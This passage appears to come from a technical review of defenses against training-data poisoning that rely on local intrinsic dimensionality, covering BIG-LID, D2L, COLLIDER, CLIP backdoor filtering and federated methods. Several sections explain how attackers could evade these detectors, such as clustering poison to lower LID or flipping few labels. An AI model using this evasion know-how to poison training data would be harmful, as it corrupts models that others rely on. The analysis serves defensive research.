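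The attack-unaware defense took 10 to 86 times as long to train as plain ridge regression, which is very fast. It was the fastest defense in eight of the ten tests, and TRIM was faster in only one. On House with boundary flipping, it took 11 times as long as ridge regression, against 20 times for TRIM and 122 times for Huber regression. The defender computes N-LID once, whereas TRIM refits the model repeatedly.

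This advantage may not hold on larger datasets, because ten times as many points require about a hundred times as many distance calculations. Weerasinghe and colleagues suggest using random mini-batches to reduce the computation.

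## Nonlinear regression: selecting influential points before measuring local dimension

A nonlinear model can curve to fit its training data, so an attacker can mislead it with poison that stays close to the clean points. In *Closing the BIG-LID*, Weerasinghe and colleagues proposed a defense for such models, BIG-LID (Balanced Information Gaussian – Local Intrinsic Dimensionality). It selects the training points that most influence the model's accuracy and uses LID only to decide which of those to distrust. In most of their tests, it gave a lower error than five other defenses. But it relies on a validation set, and the paper does not state whether that set must be free of poison.

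The models in their analysis use basis functions. A fixed function φ turns each point's features into a larger set, and ridge regression then fits a weighted sum of the new features. For example, with φ(x) = (x, x², x³), ridge regression on a single feature x produces a cubic curve instead of a straight line.

### Why LID alone was not enough

When Weerasinghe and colleagues plotted the LID values of a training set with 10% poison, the clean points obscured the poisoned ones. Suppose, for example, that a training set has 900 clean points and 100 poisoned ones. In each group, ln(LID) is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, and its mean is 1.0 for the clean points and 1.6 for the poisoned ones. Although the means are two standard deviations apart, clean points still outnumber poisoned ones by about 49 to 40 at 1.6, where poisoned points are most common. In a subset with equal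 numbers of each, poisoned points would outnumber clean ones at 1.6 by more than 7 to 1.

BIG-LID tries to find such a balanced subset. The defender computes every training point's LID once, and then:

1. trains a model on all the data;
2. ranks the training points by their influence on the validation error and takes the top s, skipping any that are already under suspicion;
3. fits a mixture of two Gaussians (bell curves) to the ln(LID) values of these s points;
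4. adds to a list of suspects every point that probably belongs to the Gaussian with the higher LID;
5. retrains the model with the same low weight on all suspects, and measures the validation error;
6. repeats steps 2 to 5 for a fixed number of rounds and returns the model with the lowest validation error.

In the published algorithm, the undefended model from step 1 isn't a candidate in step 6. A defender whose data contain no poison will therefore usually get a model that gives less weight to some clean points, even if the undefended model had a lower validation error. Adding the undefended model to the candidates would be an easy fix.

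### Ranking points by influence

The influence of a training point z is the size of the gradient of the validation error E with respect to z, meaning how fast E would change if someone moved the point slightly. E depends on z only through the model's parameters θ, so the defender multiplies two rates of change:

∇_z E = (rate at which θ changes with z) × (rate at which E changes with θ).

Training stops where the gradient of the training loss J with respect to θ is zero. If z changes, θ must change to keep that gradient at zero, so the defender can compute the derivative of θ with respect to z as −(∇_z ∇_θ J)(∇²_θ J)⁻¹.

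A ridge model with one feature and no constant shows which points score highly. Its slope is w = Σx_i y_i / S, where S = Σx_i² + λ. Differentiating gives x_i/S for a change in the response y_i and (y_i − 2w x_i)/S for a change in the feature x_i. The influence of a point is therefore proportional to √(x_i² + (y_i − 2w x_i)²). With w = 1:

| Point | x | y | Relative influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, small feature | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
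| Clean, large feature | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Wrong response, small feature | 0.2 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Wrong response, large feature | 1 | 0 | 2.24 |

The most influential point is harmful, but a clean point with an extreme feature scores more than twice as high as a point in the middle of the data with a wrong response. Similarly, Weerasinghe and colleagues found that the influential points in their datasets included a substantial share of the poisoned points, but that influence alone could not separate poisoned points from clean ones.

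The example also suggests a difficulty that they do not discuss. Clean points at the edge of the data tend to be influential and to have few close neighbours, which can give them a high LID. If it does, the clean points that pass the influence filter are harder to distinguish from poison by LID than clean points in general.

### Splitting the LID values in two

The defender fits the mixture by expectation maximization, a standard procedure that alternates between assigning points to the two Gaussians and re-estimating each Gaussian from its points. For a value z of ln(LID), the probability that it belongs to the higher Gaussian is

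π₂N₂(z) / [π₁N₁(z) + π₂N₂(z)],

where N₁ and N₂ are the two bell curves and π₁ and π₂ are the shares of points in each. In the example with 900 clean points, this probability is only 0.45 at z = 1.6. With equal shares it is 0.88, so the same LID value is much stronger evidence once the groups are balanced.

Unlike the N-LID rule, this rule treats high LID as a sign of poisoning. But each poisoned point in these experiments starts as a copy of a clean point that remains in the training set. If the attacker barely moves the copy, its nearest neighbour is almost a duplicate. With k = 20, a single neighbour at 1% of the distance to the farthest neighbour would lower an LID of 6 to about 2.6. The rule can work only if the attacker moves the points well beyond the usual spacing between neighbours.

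### The standard attack

The attacker in these experiments knows the clean training data, the learning algorithm, the penalty λ and the function φ. The attacker copies randomly chosen clean points and then solves the same two-level problem as Jagielski and colleagues' attack on linear regression, except that no coordinate of a poisoned point may move more than ε from its starting value.

At each step, the attacker computes the gradient of the validation error with the same formula that the defender uses for influence. The attacker moves the poison in the direction that raises the error, brings any coordinate that has gone beyond ε back within that limit, and retrains the model, repeating these steps until the error stops changing. All the experiments use this attack, except for one test against an attacker who deliberately keeps LID low.

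The limit ε makes the poison harder to detect but also makes the attack fairly mild. With 10% poison, the MSE of an undefended model rose by 7.4% on the Appliances dataset, 28.8% on Heart Disease and 24.4% on House. By comparison, Jagielski and colleagues multiplied a linear ridge model's MSE on their house-price data by up to 60, using attacks that could place points anywhere in the allowed range.

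Weerasinghe and colleagues conclude that nonlinear models are easier to attack than linear ones. They base this on an experiment in which the attack's effect shrank as they raised the penalty λ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁴. They describe a model with a large λ as linear, but a large λ shrinks all the weights, so the predictions approach a constant. The experiment therefore shows that a heavier penalty makes the model less sensitive to poison, which would also be true of a linear model. A heavy penalty can also raise the error on clean data, which makes the same damage look smaller as a percentage.

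### Results against five rivals

Weerasinghe and colleagues compared BIG-LID with TRIM, RANSAC and Huber regression, the rivals from their linear experiments, and with two other defenses:

- DUTI, which Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018), in *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, proposed, searches for the smallest changes to the training labels that would make the retrained model predict a few trusted items correctly. It then ranks the changed labels as likely mistakes.
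- SEVER, by Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, computes how strongly and in which direction each point's loss would shift the model's parameters. It finds the direction in which these shifts vary most, removes the points with the largest shifts along it, and repeats.

BIG-LID had the lowest error in the majority of cases. TRIM, RANSAC and Huber regression did worse than no defense in most of them.

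With 6% poison, BIG-LID kept the rise in MSE below 5% on House and Appliances. If the undefended model's MSE rose in proportion to the poison rate, it would have risen by about 15% on House, so BIG-LID made a real improvement there. On Appliances, the undefended model's MSE would have risen by only about 4.4%, so staying below 5% shows very little.

The comparison with DUTI is not quite fair. Weerasinghe and colleagues trained on the n points that DUTI ranked as least likely to have wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues designed DUTI to suggest corrections for a human expert to check, rather than to discard points. They also focused on wrong labels, whereas this attack changes features too.

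The published results are for ridge regression. Weerasinghe and colleagues expect BIG-LID to work with neural networks and support vector regression too, because both can train with weighted points. But the formula for influence is not exact for a neural network, because training does not reach a unique minimum.

### Clean points among the suspects

Weerasinghe and colleagues report that by the eightieth round, the list of suspects "comprises over 50% of poisoned data" on all three datasets, which probably means that BIG-LID had found more than half of the poisoned points. They describe the share of clean points that were listed as relatively small, but the list could still contain more clean points than poisoned ones. For example, if there were 900 clean and 100 poisoned points, a list with 10% of the clean points and 60% of the poisoned ones would contain 90 clean points and 60 poisoned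 ones.

BIG-LID found poisoned points fastest in the early rounds but added clean points at a steady rate throughout. The design of the loop may explain this. Once a point is on the list, BIG-LID doesn't consider it again, so later rounds draw on a pool with less and less poison. But a mixture of two Gaussians always has a higher component, even when every point is clean, and BIG-LID treats the points in it as suspects. Points also never leave the list, so the mistakes of one round affect every later model. Choosing the model with the lowest validation error limits the damage, because the defender can go back to an early round.

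Weerasinghe and colleagues tried removing the suspected points instead of lowering their weight, and this raised the MSE overall. They attribute the increase to the loss of clean points, which matters more where the data have little redundancy. In linear regression, all points help determine the same few coefficients, whereas a flexible curve depends much more on nearby points. Removing the only clean points in a region therefore leaves the model with no clean data to fit there.

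A low weight avoids this problem because its effect depends on the other data nearby. A suspect with a weight of 0.1 has little influence where many trusted points conflict with it, but the curve can still pass close to a suspect that has no trusted neighbours, because only the ridge penalty counteracts its influence there. Losing the clean suspects would also be unusually harmful, because BIG-LID selected them for their influence on the validation error.

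### The validation set

Weerasinghe and colleagues call BIG-LID a black-box defense, meaning that it makes no assumptions about the attack or the data. However, the defender must know the model to compute influence. BIG-LID also uses the validation set both to rank the points and to choose the final model, so poison in that set could spoil both steps.

If the validation set is a random part of the poisoned data, the trained model already comes close to minimizing the error on such data. The gradient of the validation error with respect to the parameters is then small and mostly noise. With a clean validation set, the gradient indicates which changes to the model would undo the attacker's damage.

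A more obvious problem is that poisoned validation points could lead BIG-LID to choose a worse final model. Suppose a tenth of the validation points are poisoned. One candidate has an MSE of 0.010 on the clean points and 0.110 on the poisoned ones, for an average of 0.020. Another has 0.012 and 0.050, for an average of about 0.016. BIG-LID would return the second model, although it is worse on clean data.

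Müller and colleagues faced the same problem when they designed iTrim, an improved version of TRIM. They ruled out ordinary validation for estimating the poison rate because any part of a poisoned dataset may contain poison. Instead, iTrim runs TRIM with increasing guesses of the poison rate and stops when the training loss levels off. The loss drops steeply as long as there is poison left to remove. Zhang and colleagues state the problem openly. DUTI needs trusted items that experts have verified, usually at considerable expense, and it assumes there are too few of them to train a good model.

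A defender with a clean validation set could also use it in simpler ways, such as choosing a new λ for the poisoned data or picking the best poison rate for TRIM. BIG-LID produces one candidate model per round, and the experiments ran for about 100 rounds, so some of its advantage may come from having many candidates to choose from rather than from LID. An experimenter could measure what LID adds by replacing it with the distance to the k-th neighbour, or with random numbers, and leaving the rest of the loop unchanged, but Weerasinghe and colleagues report no such test.

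### Do LID values form two Gaussians?

To justify the mixture, Weerasinghe and colleagues cite Amsaleg and colleagues' result that the LID estimator is asymptotically normal. This means that if someone repeatedly redrew the dataset and estimated the LID at one fixed location each time, the estimates would form a bell curve around the true value. But BIG-LID fits its mixture to estimates at many locations in one dataset. The distribution of those estimates also depends on how the true LID varies between locations, which the result does not restrict.

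In real data, this variation can be larger than the estimation error. On the MNIST digits, the standard deviation of LID was 43% of the mean. Estimation error would account for about a quarter of that variance at k = 20, and about a twentieth at k = 100.

The consequences are worst when the clean data have regions of different dimension. With k = 20, the estimation error in ln(LID) has a standard deviation of about 0.22. The clean regions in the earlier example, with LIDs of 3 and 12, are centred on 1.10 and 2.48, more than six standard deviations apart. A two-part mixture would separate these regions almost perfectly, and BIG-LID would treat the clean points in the region where LID is 12 as suspicious. Real datasets have such regions. *Local intrinsic dimensionality estimators based on concentration of measure* (2020) reports that the digit 1 in MNIST has a much lower local dimension than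 the other digits, and that trousers have a much lower one than the other items in a similar set of clothing images. A two-part mixture might separate 1s from other digits instead of clean images from poisoned ones.

Mixtures can also fail because the groups overlap too much. *intRinsic* (2021), which presents software for estimating intrinsic dimension, describes sorting points by dimension with a mixture based on the distances to their neighbours. A plain mixture was ineffective because components with different dimensions fitted the same points about equally well. The method became usable only with the added assumption that nearby points tend to belong to the same group. BIG-LID's mixture does not make this assumption, and adding it would be risky against an attacker who scatters poison among clean points.

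Weerasinghe and colleagues show a plot in which the ln(LID) values of the influential points do resemble two overlapping Gaussians, with most of the poison in the higher one, so the mixture can fit well in practice. On a new dataset, however, a defender could not tell from a good fit whether the higher group is poisoned.

### Why TRIM, RANSAC and Huber regression did worse than no defense

All three methods look for points that the model predicts badly, so they fail when poisoned points have small errors. The attack in these experiments tends to produce such points, because it moves each point by at most ε and a flexible model can fit the moved points. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that poisoned points which act together often have a lower loss than the clean data, because the model has already shifted towards them.

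Huber regression then gives the poison as much influence as ridge regression does, because it squares errors up to a cut-off and penalizes only larger errors more lightly. With a cut-off of 1, an error of 10 gets a penalty of 19 instead of 100. The lighter penalty applies mainly to clean points that the distorted model predicts badly. Those points correct the model less than they would under ridge regression, so the error can end up higher than with no defense.

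TRIM removes a fixed number of points, and if these are mostly clean, the poison rate goes up. Removing 100 clean points from a set of 900 clean and 100 poisoned ones raises it from 10% to 11%. Diakonikolas and colleagues saw this effect in experiments on ridge regression, where most of the simpler filters did worse than no filter because they mainly removed clean data. Weerasinghe and colleagues also blame the loss of clean points for TRIM's poor results. A flexible model may add to the problem by fitting the points in TRIM's random starting set closely and predicting the excluded points less well, so that TRIM keeps mostly the same points and discards a nearly random part of the data.

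RANSAC needs at least one random sample with little or no poison. With 10% poison, a sample of 50 points is clean about once in 200 tries. The house-price data of Jagielski and colleagues has 275 features, so a model with one weight per feature needs about 275 points, and the chance that all of them are clean is less than one in a trillion. Basis functions increase the number of weights further.

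Weerasinghe and colleagues suggest that these defenses may fail to recognize poison in complex, nonlinear data, especially when the attacker makes only small changes. Other experiments indicate that the small changes matter more than the nonlinearity. Huber regression failed even on a linear model when Jagielski and colleagues attacked it. Its MSE on the house-price data was 3.28 times that of the undefended model. iTrim worked well with nonlinear models when the poisoned responses were extreme. Müller and colleagues added 2% poison from their Flip attack to the warfarin data, which raised the mean absolute error of a nonlinear kernel ridge model from 8.41 to 10.98, and iTrim returned it to 8.41. A neural network's error rose from 10.05 to 12.33, and iTrim lowered it to 9.86.

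## Neural networks trained on wrong labels or poisoned examples

The SVM and regression defenses compute distances from the training points' features, which stay the same throughout training. Neural network researchers usually compute distances from activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Training changes the activations, so the same image can have a different LID after every epoch (one pass through the training data).

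### Distances inside the network

Pixel distance is a poor measure of how similar two images are, because shifting a photograph slightly changes most of its pixels but not its subject. The later layers of a trained network produce similar activations for images that the network has learned to treat alike, so images with nearby activations tend to show the same kind of object.

Using activations also makes plain LID sensitive to flipped labels, which have no effect on it when it is computed from raw pixels. If the network learns to label a photograph of a cat as "dog", its activations for that photograph move towards those for photographs of dogs. The drawback is that the suspect labels influence the distances the defender uses to check them.

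### The fall and rise of local dimension

In *Dimensionality-Driven Learning with Noisy Labels*, Ma and colleagues tracked LID while training networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, once with correct labels and once with 40% of the labels replaced at random. They measured LID in the second-to-last layer for 1,280 test images, in ten batches of 128, and averaged the results.

With correct labels, average LID fell and then levelled off, while accuracy on the test images rose and stabilized. With 40% wrong labels, LID fell less far and then began to rise, while test accuracy rose at first and later dropped. The trends were similar on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs.

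Their explanation is that a network first learns patterns that many images share, then memorizes the individual images whose labels don't fit. To memorize a cat image labelled as a dog, the network moves the image's activations in among those of dog images, where it is an outlier. The space around it must gain dimensions to accommodate it. The measurements support the two stages better than this mechanism, because they are averages over test images, which the network never trained on. The rise in dimensionality was therefore not confined to the mislabelled images.

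The rise may also depend on how the network is trained. *A Simple yet Effective Baseline for Robust Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2019) attributes it to poorly regularized networks, which have little to stop them from fitting the training data too closely. With stronger regularization, a developer might see no clear rise even when many labels are wrong.

### Detecting the turn and mixing the labels

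Ma and colleagues built dimensionality-driven learning (D2L) on this observation. The method starts as ordinary training. After each epoch, the developer compares the average LID with its values over the previous w epochs. Training has reached the turning point when the new average is more than two standard deviations above the mean of those earlier values.

For example, suppose w is 5 and the last five LID values were 6.0, 5.9, 5.8, 5.9 and 5.9. Their mean is 5.9 and their standard deviation is about 0.06, so the threshold for detecting a turn is just above 6.0. If LID had been falling quickly, through 8, 7, 6, 5.5 and 5, the threshold would be about 8.5. The rule therefore detects small rises only after LID has levelled off.

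At the turn, the developer restores the network from the previous epoch and continues with modified labels:

y* = α y + (1 − α) ŷ,

where y is the given label and ŷ is the network's current prediction. If a photograph has the label "dog", the network predicts "cat" and α is 0.6, the new target is 60% dog and 40% cat. In epoch i of a planned T,

α = exp(−(i/T) × LID now / lowest LID in earlier epochs).

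With T = 120, the given label has these weights:

| Epoch | LID equal to its earlier minimum | LID 50% above its minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 60 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 120 | 0.37 | 0.22 |

Much of the decline in α, the weight on the given labels, comes from the factor i/T, which grows with each epoch regardless of LID. After the turning point, the given labels lose almost two-thirds of their weight by the last epoch even if LID never rises again. Ma and colleagues report no test in which α depends on time alone, so it is unclear how much the LID ratio contributes beyond identifying the turning point.

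D2L uses a single LID average and a single α for the whole training set rather than scoring individual images. LID determines when the given labels lose weight, but which images this affects depends on the network's predictions, since mixing a label with a prediction that matches it changes nothing. If the network misclassifies a correctly labelled image, mixing reinforces the mistake.

### Accuracy with random wrong labels

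Ma and colleagues tested D2L on four datasets with 0%, 20%, 40% and 60% wrong labels, training five networks for each setting. These are some of the test accuracies, in percent:

| Dataset and share of wrong labels | Ordinary training | Best rival | D2L |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 20% | 88.02 | 96.45 | 98.84 |
| MNIST, 60% | 45.51 | 82.88 | 94.73 |
| SVHN, 20% | 79.10 | 85.51 | 87.63 |
| SVHN, 60% | 38.54 | 62.57 | 80.92 |
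| CIFAR-10, 20% | 81.52 | 84.61 | 85.13 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 67.03 | 72.41 | 72.84 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 52.88 | 60.25 | 62.20 |
| CIFAR-100, 60% | 30.09 | 41.22 | 42.27 |

D2L had the highest accuracy in all 12 settings with wrong labels, and it did about as well as ordinary training when every label was correct. Measuring LID added 1% to 2% to the training time.

On SVHN with 60% wrong labels, D2L beat the best rival by 18 percentage points, but on CIFAR-10 its lead never exceeded about half a point. Ma and colleagues write that the gap widens as the noise increases, which is true on MNIST and SVHN but not against the best rival on the other two datasets.

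The best competing method was usually forward correction, which adjusts the network's predictions with a matrix describing how often one class receives another's label. Two others, both versions of a method called bootstrapping, mix given labels with predictions as D2L does but don't use LID. On SVHN with 60% wrong labels, the better of the two reached only 47.6% accuracy. This suggests that when the mixing starts and how strong it becomes both matter. None of the competing methods stops training at the turn in LID, so the results don't show how much of the benefit comes from the mixing.

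These comparisons include only methods published up to 2017, so they don't show how D2L compares with later ones. Two later methods that use LID apply it more narrowly. *CoLafier* (2024) presents a method for cleaning up wrong labels, which estimates LID for individual training images from their neighbours in a random batch. *FedCorr* (2022) presents one for federated learning, in which many clients train a shared model without pooling their data.

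### Random errors and chosen flips

Ma and colleagues created wrong labels by replacing correct ones with other classes chosen at random. With 60% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong, about 40% of cat photographs are still labelled "cat", and only about 7% carry each of the other labels. The correct label is still by far the most common, so the network learns it first and its early predictions are a good source of corrections. An attacker who relabelled 60% of the cats as "dog" would make the wrong label the most common. The network could then learn the attacker's pattern first, and mixing its predictions into the labels would strengthen the attack. Ma and colleagues leave adversarial noise, and noise that favours particular wrong labels, to future work.

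An attacker can also do harm with far fewer flips than they tested. Dey and Islam (2026) studied FLIP, an attack that plants a backdoor by changing only labels, in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*. (FLIP is unrelated to the regression attack called Flip.) The attacker first trains networks on an ordinary backdoored dataset, with the trigger stamped on some images, and records how the networks' parameters change. The attacker then searches for labels that would make a network trained on the clean images change in the same way, and makes the label flips that score highest in this search.

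On CIFAR-10, the FLIP attack flipped 1,500 of the 50,000 training labels, including those of 1,297 truck images, about a quarter of that class. The trained network then classified 99.7% of truck images with the trigger as deer, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell by only about three percentage points. Nobody has reported how D2L performs against FLIP. With only 3% of the labels flipped, average LID might rise too little to show a clear turning point. D2L also aims to protect overall accuracy, which FLIP barely reduces.

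### Federated clients

A server in federated learning cannot inspect the clients' data, so a summary number such as average LID is useful. In *FedCorr*, the server adds up each client's LID scores over several rounds and fits a Gaussian mixture to the totals to separate clean clients from noisy ones. *FedCorr* then treats the noisy clients' high-loss examples as likely mislabeled and replaces their labels with the shared model's predictions.

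The noise in *FedCorr* is random. Each client has a fixed chance of being noisy, and a noisy client's share of wrong labels is drawn from a range that extends up to 100%. An attacker could keep its LID closer to that of the clean clients by flipping only a few labels. Even without an attack, the method could mistake a clean client for a noisy one, since unusually varied images alone might give a client a high LID.

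*GradID* (2025) describes a different use of dimension in a similar setting. Each client computes a gradient for each of its examples, meaning the direction in which that example would change the model, and sends the gradients to the server. The server estimates the intrinsic dimension of the client's whole batch of gradients and flags the batch if the estimate crosses a threshold set with trusted data. The paper tests the method on images altered to fool a trained network, so the results don't show that it can detect model updates designed to poison the shared model.

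### Removing backdoored images during training

*COLLIDER*, a method by Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, scores individual images by LID while the network is training. In each epoch, the network trains on a selected subset S of the images, usually 30% of each class. The ideal subset minimizes

Σ_i min over j in S of [d_ij + λ LID(x_j)],

where d_ij is the distance between the gradients of images i and j. The first term favours images whose gradients resemble those of many others, because the gradients of backdoored images tend to be scattered. This difference fades after the first few epochs, so LID comes in at epoch 30 or 50, once the activations have become meaningful. The second term then favours images with low LID.

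The defender measures each image's LID among images with the same label and averages it over several epochs. After every epoch, the defender permanently removes the images with the highest averages from the training set. On CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, this removes about 39 images per class after each of the 90 epochs that use LID.

Dolatabadi and colleagues poisoned 10% of one class, which on CIFAR-10 is about 500 of the 50,000 images. They used three triggers: a checkerboard patch on relabelled images, a patch on hard-to-recognize images that kept their correct labels, and faint stripes on SVHN images. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images, then the share of triggered images that the network assigned to the attacker's class, both in percent:

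| Training method | Patch, labels changed | Patch, labels unchanged | Stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2 / 100.0 | 92.5 / 100.0 | 95.8 / 77.4 |
| Gradient term only | 84.9 / 74.9 | 83.9 / 7.8 | 92.3 / 24.3 |
| COLLIDER | 80.7 / 4.8 | 82.1 / 5.2 | 89.7 / 6.2 |
| Spectral signatures | 92.1 / 1.2 | 92.2 / 0.5 | 95.4 / 77.3 |
| SPECTRE | 91.3 / 98.2 | 91.8 / 0.5 | 95.4 / 8.5 |

Spectral signatures and SPECTRE are older defenses that train a network, remove images with unusual activations and train again. Each worked well against some triggers and failed completely against one. COLLIDER kept the attack's success below 7% against all three triggers and took about a fifth less time than training twice. It lowered accuracy by 6 to 12 percentage points, which Dolatabadi and colleagues call a slight reduction. On CIFAR-10, it discards 70% of the images to remove the roughly 1% that are poisoned.

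Adding LID made the biggest difference against the patch with changed labels. With the gradient term alone, the attack's success rate had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points across runs. But only the version with LID also removes images permanently, so LID itself may not explain the whole difference. Dolatabadi and colleagues also didn't test the distance to the k-th neighbour in place of LID, so a simpler measure might have worked equally well.

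The benefit of LID nearly disappeared in some other tests. When training also used the discarded images as unlabelled data, adding LID changed the same patch attack's success rate from 4.5% to 4.1% and accuracy from 88.4% to 84.7%. Against WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the image, the success rate was 5.7% without LID and 4.3% with it, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

The defense may need some trusted data too. Dolatabadi and colleagues say it requires no clean validation data, but their appendix describes using a "clean held-out validation set" to select a model. They did not test the defense against an attacker who knew about it.

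### More poison, lower local dimension

COLLIDER assumes that backdoored images have high LID. In their study of CLIP, Huang and colleagues showed that this can reverse when the attacker adds more poison. They varied the poison rate of the small-patch attack and scored each image by its 16 nearest neighbours in a random batch of 2,048. These are the AUCs, in percent, where 50% is no better than chance:

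| Poison rate | Poisoned images expected per batch | LID | k-distance | SLOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 99.29 | 99.75 | 99.86 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 69.82 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 1% | 20 | 0.29 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 5% | 102 | 0.01 | 100.00 | 99.87 |
| 10% | 205 | 1.18 | 95.39 | 63.00 |

At a poison rate of 0.01%, a poisoned image rarely shares its batch with another. All its neighbours are clean and about equally far away, so its LID is high. At 1%, most of its nearest neighbours are other poisoned images, and almost every poisoned image has a lower LID than a typical clean one. A defender who treated low LID as suspicious would do almost perfectly at 1% and fail at 0.01%. Defenders don't usually know the poison rate, so they can't tell whether to treat low or high LID as suspicious.

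The k-distance gave the right ranking at every rate. SLOF, which compares a point's k-distance with those of its neighbours, did poorly only at 10%, where all 16 neighbours could be poisoned. Raising k to 256, more than the number of poisoned images in a typical batch, restored both scores to about 100% but left LID at 0%.

Crowding among poisoned images may also explain why attacks in *COLLIDER* succeeded more often as the share of poisoned images in the class increased. Dolatabadi and colleagues attribute this to their approximate method of choosing the subset, but the poisoned images could also have had lower LID because there were more of them. In that case, permanently removing the images with the highest LID would remove clean ones.

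One way to avoid crowding is to look for neighbours only among images known to be clean. *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) does this to detect triggered images that an attacker submits to a finished model. It compares LID with kernel density, a simpler score that is high when many clean images of the predicted class are close by. With a white square as the trigger, LID's AUC was 96.7% on handwritten digits and 99.3% on traffic signs, while density's was 100.0% and 99.3%. On faces with a more complex square trigger, LID scored 87.7% and density 99.6%. LID did better only when the trigger was a watermark spread across the face images, scoring 75.9% to density's 70.9%. LID therefore tended to rank poisoned images as more suspicious than clean ones when the poisoned images could not be each other's neighbours,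 but density was usually at least as good. Filtering a training set this way would require a trusted set of clean images, which most of the defenses here try to do without.

### Thresholds, filtering and retraining

An AUC can make a detector look more practical than it is, because a defender must choose a single cut-off. Huang and colleagues also calculated the share of clean images each score would flag at a cut-off that catches 95% of the poisoned ones. For the small patch with a ResNet-50 image network, LID would flag 3.06% and k-distance 0.32%, or about 70,000 and 7,000 false alarms on their 2.3 million images. For a trigger blended into the whole picture, LID would flag 99.5% of the clean images and k-distance 0.03%. LID had the same weakness on a larger dataset, where its AUC for the blended trigger was 48.5%, compared with 99.8% for k-distance.

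Huang and colleagues tested filtering with DAO, which uses LID only to correct a comparison of densities. They removed the 10% of images with the highest DAO scores and retrained CLIP. Most attacks then succeeded less than 1% of the time. The exceptions were a photo-filter trigger, whose success rate fell from 78.7% to 9.6%, and an attack with three triggers and several target classes, whose success rate fell from 74.7% to 15.0%. Scoring the images took 15 minutes on four graphics processors, but the defender first has to train CLIP on the poisoned data, which took about 100 processor-hours.

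They also tested an informed attacker, who interferes with training to keep the poisoned images' SLOF scores low. SLOF's AUC for detecting those images rose slightly, from 99.86% to 100%. This attacker had more power than someone who can only supply data, but the test used a single trigger and did not target LID. The table of poison rates suggests that an attacker could succeed against LID just by adding more copies of the trigger.

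### Features that never saw the labels

D2L, COLLIDER and the CLIP detectors all take their distances from a network trained on the suspect data. Dey and Islam measured how much this can matter, although they didn't test LID. They scored each image by the share of its 20 nearest neighbours that had a different label, and changed only the network that supplied the distances. For FLIP attacks that make a network mistake dogs for cats, the AUCs were:

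| Source of the distances | AUC |
|---|---|
| Network trained on the poisoned labels | 54.6% |
| DINOv2, a public image network that never saw the labels | 96.7% |
| Network trained on the correct labels | 99.5% |

The last row is a control, since a defender with correct labels would not need to check them. It shows that the low score in the first row comes from training on poisoned labels, not from a weakness of the network. As the network learns the flipped labels, it moves those images among others with the same label, so their labels now match their neighbours' labels. Ma and colleagues attribute rising LID to the same movement. A mislabelled image may therefore stand out while the network is moving it and become harder to find afterwards.

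The same distortion could affect LID, because LID is computed from the same distances. An obvious experiment would be to compute same-class LID from DINOv2's activations and compare it with the simple neighbour check.

Dey and Islam also found that better detection doesn't always make the retrained model safer. They compared Confident Learning, an established method for finding label errors, with a check that asks whether an image resembles the average of another class more than its own. Confident Learning had the higher AUC on two of four pairs of classes, but on the dog and cat pair it left the attack 2.6 times as successful as the other check did. Beyond a certain point, catching more of the flipped labels no longer reduced the attack's success.

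The class-average check gave the best protection against the original attack. On the truck and deer pair, it needed to delete only 6% of the data, while SPECTRE deleted 20% and protected the model less well. On the other three pairs, about a quarter of the attack's success remained. Dey and Islam then let the attacker use their scoring code to choose which labels to flip. The class-average check was the first to fail, even though the attacker did not redesign the rest of the attack.

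## Poisoners who keep local dimension low

BIG-LID appears to be the only poisoning defense based on local dimension that its designers tested against an attacker who knew about it. The attack raised the model's error by less than 1%, but that result doesn't justify Weerasinghe and colleagues' conclusion that BIG-LID "makes adaptive attacks impractical". Their attacker relied on a search method that handles LID badly, and a poisoner can lower a point's LID much more simply by putting another poisoned point next to it.

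### A penalty for high local dimension

BIG-LID treats influential points with high LID as suspects, so an attacker who knows this wants poison that does damage and has a low LID. Weerasinghe and colleagues acknowledge that such an attacker could move points in directions that barely change their LID, or that lower it as fast as possible. To model this, they had the attacker maximize

E − a Σ LID(x_i),

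where E is the validation error of the model trained on the poisoned data, the sum runs over the poisoned points, and a sets how much damage the attacker will give up for a lower LID. With a = 0, this is the standard attack from their other experiments. The attacker still moves the points step by step along the gradient.

Weerasinghe and colleagues report that with 10% poison, the MSE rose by less than 1% on House, Appliances and Heart Disease, compared with 24%, 7% and 29% under the standard attack.

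*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) attributes the failure to how the LID estimator chooses neighbours, and Weerasinghe and colleagues cite it in support of their result. At each step, the attacker computes how LID would change if the point's k nearest neighbours stayed the same. But a low LID may require different neighbours, and the gradient contains no information about points outside the current set. The search therefore heads in a poor direction.

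### Missing measurements

If the explanation is correct, this attacker's search didn't find damaging poison with low LID, but that gives no reason to think none exists. The published result also leaves out most of what a reader would need to judge how hard the attacker tried.

It is unclear which model the 1% figure describes. The figures for the standard attack match those for an undefended model. If the figure for the adaptive attack also comes from an undefended model, the poison was harmless even without BIG-LID, and the experiment did not test the defense. If it comes from a protected model, readers need to know how much damage the same poison did without protection. An attack that raised the undefended error by 20% and the defended error by 1% would be good evidence for BIG-LID.

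Weerasinghe and colleagues also give no results for different values of a. They describe the attack as having "0.1 severity" without defining the term, which could refer to a or to the limit on how far each point may move. The choice of a matters because the two parts of the objective have very different scales. If the MSE is 0.02, raising it by a quarter improves the attacker's objective by 0.005. With 90 poisoned points, lowering each one's LID by 0.1 reduces the sum by 9. When a = 0.1, that reduction improves the objective by 0.9, which is 180 times as much as the increase in MSE does. The attacker would therefore give up nearly all the damage for a trivial reduction in LID. The two gains are equal only when a is about 0.0006.

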